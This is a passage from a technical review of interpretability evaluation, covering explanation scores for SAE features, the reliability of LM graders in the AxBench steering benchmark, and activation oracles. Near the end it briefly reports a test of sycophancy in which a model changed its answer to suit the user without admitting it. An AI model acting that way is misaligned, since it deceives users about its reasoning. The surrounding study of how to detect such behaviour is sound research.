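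Some of the rules' scores are also uncertain. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the code and had to infer which version of the code Neuronpedia used. If the marks in the inactive texts were placed at random instead, the middle-token rule would score 0.880. That is still above the language models' average, but the rule would beat them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The counting rule doesn't depend on where the marks are, so its score is more certain. Chen chose the rule that uses the order of the texts after seeing the data, which may have raised that rule's score slightly.

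Cues are a bigger problem when a scorer learns from data that contain them. Chen trained a small model to predict where features are active, using the centred texts of 360 features. The model reached a correlation of 0.526 on features it hadn't seen. The same model trained without explanations reached 0.438, 83% of that. On ordinary texts, the model trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

### Shuffled explanations

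A direct way to check whether a scorer uses the explanation is to give it the explanation of a different feature. The score should then drop sharply, unless the scorer relies on some other cue.

Chen ran this control on ordinary web text for 49 features. Each feature had ten 64-token passages, five with the activation at a random position and five chosen at random. Predicting activity from the best single position scored only 0.015, so the control had removed the position cue.

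| Scorer | Correct explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Both models evidently use the explanations. Jev's score is also well above 0.166, the most a scorer could get on average from knowing only each passage's average activation. Most of Jev's score, 0.285, comes from identifying the right tokens within a passage.

An explanation can score higher than a randomly chosen one and still be wrong. For a feature that responds to opening braces, "references to JSON objects" is inaccurate, but it predicts the feature's activity much better than an explanation about baseball does. Paulo and colleagues report a median fuzzing score of 0.51 for random explanations and 0.76 for the features' own explanations. Many flawed explanations could produce a gap that large. A harder control would use the explanations of similar features,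 or slightly broader and narrower versions of the correct one.

### Correct explanations that reveal little about the model

An explanation can also be correct and score well although the feature reflects nothing that the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models that had never been trained themselves. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared several versions of each:

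- the normal trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the vectors the model starts from for each token;
- the model in its initial state, before any training;
- a control in which the trained model receives a new random vector every time a token appears, so that it can't recognise even repeated words.

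For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen features and scored the explanations by fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. On the smallest model, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

A network with random weights still turns each word into a consistent pattern, which an SAE can learn to recognise. In the untrained version of the largest model, one feature is active on "papers", and its explanation correctly describes this. However, the explanation describes the input text rather than anything learned in training.

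Heap and colleagues could distinguish the trained model from the randomised ones by measuring how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. Features in the trained model respond to a greater variety of tokens in later layers, while those in the randomised models mostly respond to one or a few tokens at every layer. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. A benchmark could report this spread next to the explanation score, although a feature can respond to many tokens without representing an abstract concept.

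The control is also relevant to Chen's findings. Heap and colleagues based their fuzzing test on Paulo and colleagues' method, so its marks may well have contained similar cues. If Llama had relied on those cues, its scores on the control should have been high too. They were close to chance, which suggests that Llama mostly judged whether the marked words fitted the explanation.

Paulo and colleagues tested a different random baseline, a random SAE on a trained language model. Its median fuzzing score was 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained SAE. Explanation scores can therefore distinguish a useless SAE from a trained one, even when they don't show whether the language model was trained.

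A neuron in a trained model may have a high-scoring explanation without affecting the model's answers. Huang and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They ran the model on the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023, then copied the activations of selected neurons from that run into the run on the original prompt. If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. Other tasks involved converting units, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital.

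For each task, the researchers ranked the neurons in a layer by how well GPT-4's explanations linked them to the relevant concept, then swapped increasing shares of them. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, and they had more effect only for numbers. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of these accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. So the layer contained neurons that mattered for the task, but the explanations didn't help find them. No single neuron changed the answer on its own, so these results may partly reflect the choice to explain individual neurons rather than groups of neurons or SAE features.

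A feature with a clear effect on the output can also have an explanation that scores poorly. Paulo and colleagues found that raising the value of one feature in Gemma-2-9B makes the model write words about reputation. The feature's detection score is only 0.6, because the contexts that activate it are hard to describe. Among the features they tested, those with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly clearer effects on the output. A low explanation score is therefore a poor reason to rule out a feature for steering.

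### Scores that change with the setup

Even without a cue, a wrong explanation can get a high score by luck. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much explanation scores change when the same features are tested in slightly different ways. They used about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied one thing at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of active texts from it, the language model writing the explanation, and the wording of the explanation.

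The table shows the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value near 1 means features keep their scores when the setup changes, while a value near 0 means a feature's score in one version barely predicts its score in another. Each cell gives Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
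|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of active texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Model writing the explanation | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The random draw of texts almost completely changes how features rank, though it should make little difference. For simulation, detection and purity scores, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as they would by chance. A researcher who runs the test once and picks the features with the highest-scoring explanations may therefore be picking those that happened to get a favorable draw. Comparing the explanations from different draws wouldn't reveal the problem, because their wording stayed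 similar even when the scores changed a lot.

The effect of changing the text collection is harder to interpret, since a feature for computer code might reasonably score differently on GitHub and Wikipedia. But the scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, two general collections. Small samples may have made the instability worse, since a rare feature would be active on only a few of the texts. The sample from each collection had 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens in total, while Paulo and colleagues used 10 million.

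Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that choices in the test affect scores more than the type of SAE does. For simulation on Pythia, which texts are drawn accounts for 59% of the variance, and the type of SAE accounts for less than 7%. Their formal test compares the combined variance from all four choices with the variance from the type of SAE. This makes their conclusion easier to reach, but here the variance from the draw of texts would be enough by itself to support it.

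The average scores of two SAEs tested in the same way can still differ reliably, even if the ranking of their individual features is mostly noise, because random variation in individual scores largely cancels out in an average. If luck changes each feature's score by about 0.2, it changes the average over 250 features by only about 0.013. Averages from different papers are harder to compare. For the same Pythia SAE, the average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending only on the collection of texts.

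## How far can the LM grader be trusted?

An LM grader may rate the same answer differently on a second run, be consistent but disagree with people, or make mistakes that affect one steering method more than another. All three change the published scores, but in a large test usually only the third changes the ranking of methods. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) borrow two terms from the social sciences, calling a measurement unreliable when it has random error and invalid when it has systematic error. They find that research on LM graders has focused more on reliability than on validity.

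### What a wrong zero does to the score

Suppose a steered answer expresses the concept well, stays on topic and reads fluently, so a careful person would rate it 2 on all three. If the grader misses the concept and rates it 0, the overall score, which is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, falls from 2 to 0.

Suppose the grader makes this mistake on 20% of good answers. Method A gets 35 of its 100 answers fully right, method B gets 30, and all the other answers deserve zero.

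| What the grader does | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Misses the concept in 20% of good answers from both methods | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Misses the concept in 20% of good answers from A only | 0.56 | 0.60 |

A keeps its lead when the grader's mistakes affect both methods equally, but falls behind B when they affect only A, which could happen if A tends to express concepts without naming them.

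The opposite mistake, detecting a concept that isn't there, can reverse a ranking even if the grader treats every text alike. Suppose method C gets 12 of 100 answers right and garbles the rest, while method D gets 10 right and leaves the other 90 unsteered. Their average scores should be 0.24 and 0.20. If the grader detects a faint trace of the concept in 5% of the unsteered answers, each of those gets 1 for concept, 2 for instruction-following and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. D's average rises to about 0.27, while C's stays at 0.24 because garbled answers get zero for fluency whatever their concept rating. A lenient concept grader therefore favours weak steering. The error of about 0.07 in this example would be large next to the 0.165 that SAE features average in AxBench.

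### Does the grader agree with itself?

AxBench runs GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 1.0, so the model picks each word at random according to its own probabilities. The model writes a short explanation before each rating, and a different explanation could lead to a different rating. Wu and colleagues report that asking for the explanation first gave much better ratings than asking for the number alone.

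Averaging over thousands of answers reduces the effect of random grading errors but doesn't cancel them, because an answer that deserves a 2 can only lose points and one that deserves a 0 can only gain them. These errors therefore make the scores of good and bad methods more similar. If the 20% miss rate in the example were due to random errors, grading each answer three times and taking the majority would cut it to about 10%. Repeated grading wouldn't help if the grader missed the concept in the same answers every time.

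The wording of the prompt can also change what a rating means. Chehbouni and colleagues compared how three papers asked LM graders to rate fluency on SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people had already rated. The original instructions asked people to rate, on a scale of 1 to 5, whether individual sentences were grammatical and well written. One paper wrote its own definition and used a scale of 1 to 3. Another told the grader that one star meant "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. The third gave no definition.

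AxBench's concept-rating prompt instructs the grader to ignore grammar and logical coherence, but it reserves a 2 for concepts that the text integrates naturally. These instructions can conflict when a concept appears clearly in ungrammatical or incoherent text, and a slightly different prompt might change how the grader resolves the conflict.

### Agreement with people on steered text

In a small trial, Jørgensen and Hansen compared GPT-4o mini's ratings of steered text with those of bachelor's students in Denmark. The students tended to give higher ratings on some scores, which suggests that published steering scores may be a little too low. Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that the grader favours particular methods, but they don't report agreement figures and say a larger study may be needed.

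A small trial could easily fail to detect a bias large enough to matter. If the grader misses 20% of the good answers from one method and 10% from another, detecting the difference takes about 100 good answers from each method, which gives the difference a standard error of 0.05. If only one answer in ten is good, as is roughly true of SAE features in AxBench, people would have to read about 1,000 answers to find 100 good ones.

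The share of matching ratings would be a poor way to report such a comparison. Suppose people find the concept in 10 of 100 answers, and the grader gives all 100 a zero. The two match in 90% of cases, but the grader is useless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In this example $p_e$ is also 0.9, so $\kappa$ is 0. Perfect agreement would give 1.

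In the appendix that describes their grader, Wu and colleagues justify its design by their own trials of different prompts and give no figures for agreement with people. Their detection test offers an indirect check, because the prompting baseline in that test is the same GPT-4o mini grader, rating whether a text contains the concept. Its mean AUC of 0.929 limits how often it can be wrong. Suppose for simplicity that it gives only 0 or 2, misses the concept in a share $m$ of the positive texts and sees it in a share $f$ of the negative ones. With ties counted as half,

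$$\mathrm{AUC} = 1 - \frac{m + f}{2}$$

so $m + f$ is about 0.14. The grader might miss 14% of positives and raise no false alarms, or miss 7% and raise false alarms on 7% of negatives. Some of these apparent errors may come from wrong labels on the texts. On the other hand, GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts itself, and they are mostly fluent. It probably makes more mistakes on steered text, which is often neither.

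### The human ratings behind Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues compared an LM grader's ratings with people's on a related task. They built Steerling-8B, a language model that routes its predictions through named concepts from their Atlas library. To check the library, they had the grader rate how relevant tags and concepts were to about 2.9 million passages, on a scale of 1 to 5, and had people do the same for samples of 50 passages. The people's ratings followed the grader's but were about 0.4 points higher. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the grader's scores are, if anything, too low.

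The effect of such a gap depends on the test's threshold. Madsen and colleagues count any rating of 2 or more as a success, and 97.5% of the tags pass on the grader's ratings, so more generous raters could hardly change the result. In AxBench, the important threshold is between 0 and 1, and most answers steered with SAE features get a 0 on at least one rating. Raters who were more generous by a similar amount could raise those scores considerably.

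The passages in this comparison were ordinary web text, code, mathematics and academic writing. People and the grader may disagree more on broken or repetitive text, which strong steering often produces.

In a separate study, Madsen and colleagues tested whether the concept names written by a language model made sense to people. Nine people saw only the words most strongly associated with a concept, wrote a name for it and rated how coherent the words were. Eight people then rated several candidate names for each word list. They didn't know where a name came from, saw the names in random order and never rated their own.

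| Candidate name | Mean rating (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Written by the language model | 3.98 |
| Written by another person | 3.50 |
| Belongs to a concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| Belongs to a nearby concept in the library's taxonomy | 2.08 |
| Deliberately generic | 1.62 |

The wrong names got much lower ratings, so people weren't just approving anything plausible. These 1,025 ratings cover 34 concepts. The study shows that people can recognise a concept in the list of tokens it promotes, which makes the grader's task meaningful. Madsen and colleagues take this as support for using an LM grader to judge how well those tokens match the concept's name. But the study tested the names rather than the grader, so it doesn't show that the grader would rate the matches as people do.

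A grader can also agree with people on average but disagree on individual answers. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five language models write one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated all the interpretations, and trained people rated 60 of them. The grader and the people broadly agreed on which models did better, but not on the size of the scores. On individual remarks, they differed most over nuanced and non-literal interpretations.

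The human raters judged only 12 interpretations from each model. They also used different criteria from the grader's, which may explain part of the disagreement. Han and colleagues recommend using LM graders to rule out weak models rather than to replace people. For steering, this would mean trusting the grader when it scores prompting (0.894) far above a linear probe (0.098), but not when it gives two methods similar scores.

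### Repeated words and indirect expressions

Jørgensen and Hansen noticed several answers that received a concept rating of 0 although they matched the concept or came close. The table shows four of these, plus an answer about Walt Disney from their general examples. The last column gives the overall score each answer would have received with a concept rating of 2.

| Steered answer | Instruction | Fluency | Overall score with concept at 2 |
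|---|---|---|---|
| "Training": draws a house out of the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Calculates a restaurant tip while inserting gold, silver and bronze medals | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Spain": writes a code comment in Spanish | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "Cavalry": adds a horse to a sentence about a chicken | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| "Ornithology": describes Walt Disney as a bird raised among finches | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

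In three of the five cases, the overall score would be zero anyway because the answer also failed on another rating. The grader's strictness therefore skews the overall score less than the concept rating alone, which Jørgensen and Hansen use to judge whether their feature labels are right. It could also distort plots of the concept rating against the instruction rating, especially at high steering strengths, where text tends to become incoherent.

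Some of these may not be mistakes. A horse isn't cavalry, and a comment in Spanish isn't about Spain. The grader is given only the label, and "training" could mean teaching a skill rather than lifting weights. A fuller description of each concept might fix some of these cases without any change to the grader. Jørgensen and Hansen found the examples while reading their results, so the examples don't show how common the problem is. All the steered answers are public, so other researchers could count how often it occurs.

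For the house and the tip, another explanation is that the broken text lowered the grader's concept rating, although the prompt told it to ignore grammar. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that LM graders often mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance, and apply criteria differently from how the prompt defines them. If that happens here, the ratings may not measure separate things, even though each has its own prompt. One could test this by shuffling the words of answers that clearly express a concept. Shuffling should sharply lower the fluency rating but barely change the concept rating, provided the words alone still make the concept obvious.

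The grader can also give too much credit for a literal mention of the concept. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered towards posters, the model wrote a concert review in which the orchestra delivered "intense, evocative posters", and the grader gave the review a 1 for the concept. The answer about "good evening" in French got a 2 for alcohol because of a single added warning about drinking.

If the grader scores literal mentions of a concept higher than indirect ones, prompting may have an advantage. The prompt names the concept, so the model is likely to repeat the name in its answer. Steering with an SAE feature changes the activations without giving the model the label, so the model may produce related words instead. Researchers could test this by having people rate only answers that contain none of the label's words. If people mark the concept as present in many more of these answers than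 the grader does, the grader is biased towards methods that name the concept.

### Surface cues and grader swaps

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, measured how graders react to things that don't affect the quality of an answer. They took answers to 4,500 questions and changed details such as length, tone or stated author while keeping the content the same. Some changes were tiny, such as putting "GPT-2:" in front of the answer or adding that 92% of reviewers had found it helpful. Seven models, including GPT-4o mini, rated the answers from 1 to 10. Unfavourable cues shifted the ratings more than favourable ones did.

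Few of these cues should matter much in AxBench. Steered answers rarely claim to have good reviews, and the 128-token limit allows little difference in length. Tone is more of a concern because steering towards a concept such as enthusiasm changes the tone. But every method that succeeds in steering towards enthusiasm makes the same change, so this would probably distort comparisons between concepts more than between methods. Xu and colleagues also asked for one rating of overall quality. A narrower question, such as whether a concept is present, may be less open to bias.

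Having a different model rate the same steered answers tests more directly whether a ranking depends on the grader. Comparing published studies can't replace this test, because the studies differ in other ways too. Arad and colleagues, for example, changed the instructions and the averaging as well as the grader. Sometimes it is also unclear which model did the grading. Jørgensen and Hansen name GPT-4o in their methods and GPT-4o mini in their discussion.

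Swapping the grader costs little. Wu and colleagues paid $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for GPT-4o mini. At those prices, re-rating the 2,500 test answers for one method at one layer would cost about a dollar if a rating takes about 450 input tokens and 100 output tokens.

This would leave one influence of the old grader in place, because its ratings determined the steering strength used to produce each concept's test answers. To remove it, researchers would have to re-rate the answers at all 14 strengths and choose the strengths again, which would cost about $27 per method and layer. If the ranking stayed the same, the quirks of a single grader couldn't explain it, though errors that both graders share still could.

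### When related models write the labels, the texts and the grades

In AxBench, OpenAI models helped produce the labels, the texts and the grades. A steering method that relies more on GPT-4o mini could gain more from this overlap.

LoRA, LoReFT and ReFT-r1 are trained to make the model produce positive texts that GPT-4o mini wrote, so they may pick up its style as well as the way it portrays each concept. Prompting uses an instruction that GPT-4o mini wrote. Difference-in-means uses the same positive texts but keeps only an average of their activations. An SAE learns from ordinary text, so only its label comes from an OpenAI model.

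AxBench's steering scores fall in roughly this order, with prompting and the finetuning methods at the top and SAE features near the bottom. The leading methods also have other advantages, such as Gemma's training to follow instructions, so the order doesn't prove that the grader is biased. Using GPT-4o mini's texts isn't enough for a high score. The linear probe learns from the same texts and scores even lower than the SAE features. Wu and colleagues trained a single added vector to make the positive texts more likely, and this supervised steering vector averages only 0.026.

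Xu and colleagues note that earlier studies have found LM graders to be biased toward their own writing. In AxBench, Gemma writes all the steered answers, so GPT-4o mini never grades its own text directly. But LoRA finetunes Gemma on texts written by GPT-4o mini, so its answers may sound like GPT-4o mini's. To measure the effect, researchers could generate the training texts with two models from different developers and use both as graders. If LoRA scored higher when the same model wrote the training texts and graded the answers, the difference would show how much LoRA gains from the match.

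Jørgensen and Hansen's tags remove one step that relied on a language model, because people wrote the labels. But an OpenAI model still graded the answers, and GPT-4o mini still wrote the instructions for prompting.

The Atlas library had a similar loop. One model, Mistral Small 3.1, wrote the tags for the passages, rated how coherent the clusters of tags were, and named the clusters that passed. Madsen and colleagues ran their human study because they recognised that a language model could give a fluent name to an accidental cluster and that a grader might then approve it.

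The study suggests that the loop let some weak concepts through. To pass, a cluster needed a coherence score of at least 9 out of 10 for the tags at its centre, 8 for random tags and 7 for tags at its edge. But when people rated the word lists for 100 concepts in the finished library, they judged the list incoherent or noisy in 17% of responses and borderline in another 27%. The comparison isn't exact, because people judged words from the passages while Mistral Small judged the tags, and some lists may have been worse than the concepts behind them.

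### Making the grades more trustworthy

Jørgensen and Hansen point out that AxBench gives its grader detailed instructions but no worked examples, and they suggest adding some, though they didn't test this. Examples could settle borderline questions, such as whether a comment in Spanish counts as expressing "Spain". But if the examples came mainly from one method's answers, the grader might become more accurate for that method than for others. It would be safer to draw them from all the methods and from concepts outside the test.

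Taking the majority vote of several graders reduces errors only when the graders make different mistakes. If three models all understood "training" as teaching, they would outvote a person who had exercise in mind. Graders from different developers are less likely to share a preference for one model's style, but they may still have learned similar habits from similar text.

Xu and colleagues use interpretability methods to correct graders' biases. In three open models, they found directions along which the surface cues shift the grader's activations. Adding such a direction to the activations reproduced the bias on unaltered answers, and subtracting it restored normal ratings on altered ones. Random directions of the same length had roughly a tenth of the effect. A simple classifier that used these directions predicted which ratings would drop, with an AUC of 0.82 on three new benchmarks,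 compared with about 0.63 for one that used only the text. Benchmark designers could use these predictions to decide which answers people should check. But the method requires access to the grader's activations, which OpenAI doesn't provide for GPT-4o mini, and it covers only biases that researchers have thought to look for.

Blind comparison keeps expectations about a method from influencing the ratings. AxBench's grader is already blind, because its prompts don't mention which method produced an answer. People who check the grader should work blind too, as they did in Madsen and colleagues' study. That study's use of wrong names would also work well for steering. Researchers could ask the grader whether an answer about baseball expresses "cricket" or an unrelated concept. This would show how often it reports concepts that aren't there, without human ratings.

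In another kind of blind comparison, the grader sees two answers and chooses the one that expresses the concept better. This avoids the difficult choice between a score of 0 and a score of 1, but the order of the answers can affect the grader's choice, so each pair needs to be rated in both orders. The preferred answer may also still be a bad one.

The most direct correction uses a random sample of answers that people have scored. The grader rates all $N$ answers, and people rate $n$ of them. With $g$ for the grader's overall score, $h$ for the human one and $S$ for the sample, the corrected average is

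$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in S}(h_j - g_j)$$

In the earlier example, the grader's mistakes lowered method A's score from 0.70 to 0.56. Suppose people score 200 of 2,500 such answers. On average, they would find 14 answers that the grader scored 0 but should have scored 2. The human scores would therefore be higher by an average of 28/200 = 0.14, and adding this to 0.56 gives the correct 0.70. The standard error of the correction is about 0.036. Using the 200 human scores alone would give a standard error of 0.067, so the grader's ratings are still useful even though they are biased.

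Each method needs its own sample of human-rated answers, because the grader may make different mistakes on different methods. With 200 answers from each of two methods, the standard error of the difference between their corrected scores would be about 0.05, so a gap of 0.10 would be barely distinguishable from noise. People also have to give all three ratings for every sampled answer, because correcting the average concept rating alone wouldn't correct the overall score.

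The corrected score is only as reliable as the human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues describe a long history of studies that gave human raters vague criteria and got inconsistent results. If raters can't agree on whether a horse counts as "cavalry", the corrected score will depend on who rated the answers. Having several people rate each answer would reveal such disagreements, and defining the concept more precisely beforehand could prevent many of them.

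## Do these scores show what the model itself uses?

Even with a perfect grader, high detection and steering scores would not show that the model uses a representation in its own computation. Detection can pick up information that the model carries but never uses, and steering can work through a change that never occurs in normal use.

### An activation with three numbers

Suppose the activation at some layer consists of three numbers, $(a, b, c)$. It is $(1, 1, 0)$ on texts about JSON and $(0, 0, 0)$ on all other texts. The later layers ignore $b$ and write JSON in proportion to $a + c$.

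| Number | Detects JSON? | Does raising it change the output? | Does setting it to zero change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $b$ | Yes | No | No |
| $c$ | No | Yes | No |

A detector that reads $b$ has an AUC of 1, although the model doesn't use $b$. Deleting every layer after the one where the researcher takes the activation would leave all the AUCs unchanged, so an AUC can't show what those layers do with the information.

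Steering does involve the later layers, but it gives them an input the researcher made. Raising $c$ makes the model write JSON, but $c$ is always zero in normal use, so the model never relies on it.

Deletion comes closer to testing what the model uses, but it can miss cases. If the later layers took the larger of $a$ and $b$ instead, setting either one to zero would leave the output unchanged, even though the model uses both.

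### Good detectors that steer badly

AxBench shows the same separation between detection and steering. Choosing SAE features on training data improved detection but not steering, and the linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst at steering. The vector that Wu and colleagues trained only for steering barely steered the model but detected concepts well, with an AUC of 0.912.

AxBench tests eight activation methods on both concept detection and steering. In 17 of the 28 possible pairs of these methods, the method with the better average detection score also has the better average steering score, compared with 14 pairs expected by chance.

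One reason is that a good detector has to cancel out irrelevant variation, while a good steering vector shouldn't. Let $z$ be 1 for JSON texts and 0 for others, and let $n$ be background variation, such as how formal the text is. Suppose two entries of the activation are

$$x = z + n, \qquad y = n$$

The difference $x - y$ equals $z$ exactly, so a probe with the direction $(1, -1)$ separates the texts perfectly. But steering along $(1, -1)$ lowers $y$ as much as it raises $x$, and JSON never changes $y$. Difference-in-means gives $(1, 0)$, a noisier detector that matches the change JSON makes. More generally, if $\delta$ is the difference between the two groups' averages and both groups are normally distributed with covariance $\Sigma$, the best linear detector is $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which points the same way as $\delta$ only in special cases.

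A single direction can still detect a concept and steer the model reasonably well, as in ReFT-r1. Such a direction is useful, but it could work through a combination of something like $c$ and something like $b$.

### Do SAEs with better explanations steer better?

Researchers often pick an SAE because its features have accurate explanations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tests whether SAEs with more accurate explanations are also better for steering. The paper trains 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, it computes an average explanation score, then applies the AxBench steering test to 100 features.

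Across all pairs of SAEs, Kendall's rank correlation between the two scores is 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Without ties, this coefficient is the share of pairs that the two scores order the same way minus the share they order differently, so the scores agree on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The correlation seems to depend on the SAE. It is strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and about zero or negative in the two densest groups. Each group has only 15 SAEs, so these values are rough. For the gated SAE, one of the five designs, the correlation is −0.20, but its interval includes zero.

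The weak correlation between explanation scores and steering scores may be partly due to the labels. A wrong label lowers the explanation score, and it also lowers the steering score because the grader checks the output for the concept the label names. The two scores could therefore be correlated even if features with clear meanings had no special influence on the output.

When the paper keeps only the features that most change the model's confidence in its next token, the correlation falls to about zero. The paper interprets this as a sign that interpretability is irrelevant for the features that steer best. The selection itself could cause some of the drop, since it removes many weak features and may leave the SAEs with more similar steering scores. The results also compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the better-explained features within one SAE steer better than the others.

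### Steering vectors and the matching SAE features

*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) tested whether an SAE breaks a steering vector down into the feature for its concept and little else, as one might expect if a vector for JSON works by activating the model's representation of JSON. The tests covered 950 concepts from AxBench and a security dataset, with four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The matching feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, or about four of the 950. Random choice would find about one if the SAE had 16,384 features, a common size for Gemma Scope. The result was not significantly better than chance for any of the 20 combinations of method and layer.

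Some vectors lined up with SAE features, but mostly with features for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed the model's behaviour most, yet they were almost at right angles to the features for their concepts.

The SAE may be at fault, however, because the test assumes that the feature with the matching label is the right one. AxBench's detection results suggest that it often isn't. A steering vector that contained a better feature with a different label would count as a failure in Shukla's test. Feature absorption could also hide a match by spreading a general concept over many narrow features. Jørgensen and Hansen used Stack Exchange data to choose and label features, and found these features "surprisingly causal" of their new labels. This suggests that the dictionary contains usable features under the wrong names.

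A steering vector is also an unusual input for an SAE, which is trained on activations. A difference-in-means vector can point away from a feature as well as towards it, but an SAE's feature values can't be negative, so its encoder can't represent the part that points away.

Two checks would help settle who is right. Researchers could repeat the test with the features that best detect each concept, whatever their labels. They could also construct vectors from known features, add some noise and see how often the procedure recovers those features. If it failed on the constructed vectors, its failure on real steering vectors would be weak evidence about those vectors.

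Bad labels are a less likely explanation for the formatting result, which agrees with the evidence that AxBench's positive and negative texts differ in format. A vector can also steer well without resembling the model's own representation. In the three-number example, $(1, 5, 0)$ has the same effect on the output as $(1, 0, 0)$ because the later layers don't use $b$, but the two vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.20. Gradient descent doesn't favour $(1, 0, 0)$ unless training penalises the unused component.

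### Do descriptions in words add anything to the text?

Activation oracles and similar methods use a language model to describe an activation. That model could recover the input text from the activation, then answer using the text and its own knowledge of the world. Its answer would then show nothing about how the model under study processed the text.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with questions such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. One method they tested, LIT, fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about activations, using a dataset also used to train the activation oracle. On Llama 3.1 8B, LIT answered 64% of the questions correctly, and so did the same Llama model when given the text and the question but no activations.

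They then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations. An ordinary Llama model that read the reconstructed text also averaged about 64% over the six tasks. The equal scores don't prove that LIT works by reconstructing the text, but they show that the benchmark can't be used to tell whether it does.

A better test needs facts that the target model knows and the describing model doesn't. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target model on biographies of invented people. When the attributes fitted what the names suggested, LIT named the right country for 72% of the people. When the researchers shuffled the attributes between people before training, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%, so it had probably been guessing from the names. With wholly invented names and attributes, LIT and a second method, Patchscopes, both scored zero on all six attributes.

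The scores of zero may exaggerate the problem. The target model had learned the facts about the invented people, since it could answer questions about them, but an activation in its first 15 layers may not contain a person's favourite drink before anyone asks about it. In a follow-up with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe scored only 0.18 to 0.38, so the information may have been hard for any method to read.

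This explanation applies less well to the reverse test, in which Li and colleagues taught the invented biographies to the describing model and not to the target. LIT then gave answers that matched the biographies 12–45% of the time, although the target's activations couldn't contain them. Guessing among ten answers would produce some of these matches, but the higher scores suggest that the describing model was answering from its own training.

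### The dispute over activation oracles

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, examined the released oracles for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In about 600,000 of its million training examples, an oracle has to produce words near the activation, so it is heavily trained to recover text. The researchers call this text inversion and designed tests in which it wouldn't help.

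One test used neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's reasoning about two versions of a problem. One version was complete, and the other left out a necessary fact. The phrase was identical in both versions, but the activations came from different contexts. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact. In another test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. It kept giving 10 and 12, whether the correct answer was 138 or −8369.

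These failures could mean either that the information was absent or that the oracle couldn't express it. A probe trained on the same neutral phrases would help, because if it could tell the complete problems from the incomplete ones, the information was present and the oracle failed to express it. Jakkli and colleagues did train a probe in their test of sycophancy, where the model changed its answer to suit the user without admitting it. The oracle's AUC was 0.60 and the probe's was 0.77, but they evaluated the probe on its own training data, so its score is probably too high.

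Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reply in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that such tests can underestimate an oracle. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, which lowers their accuracy even when they give "Yes" a higher probability on the examples where it is correct. On a sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83.

This can't explain the 0.60 that Jakkli and colleagues report, since that is already an AUC. But their dataset had only ten prompts with the user's hint and ten without. If each prompt counts once, the standard error is about 0.13, so the result is compatible with chance and nearly compatible with 0.83.

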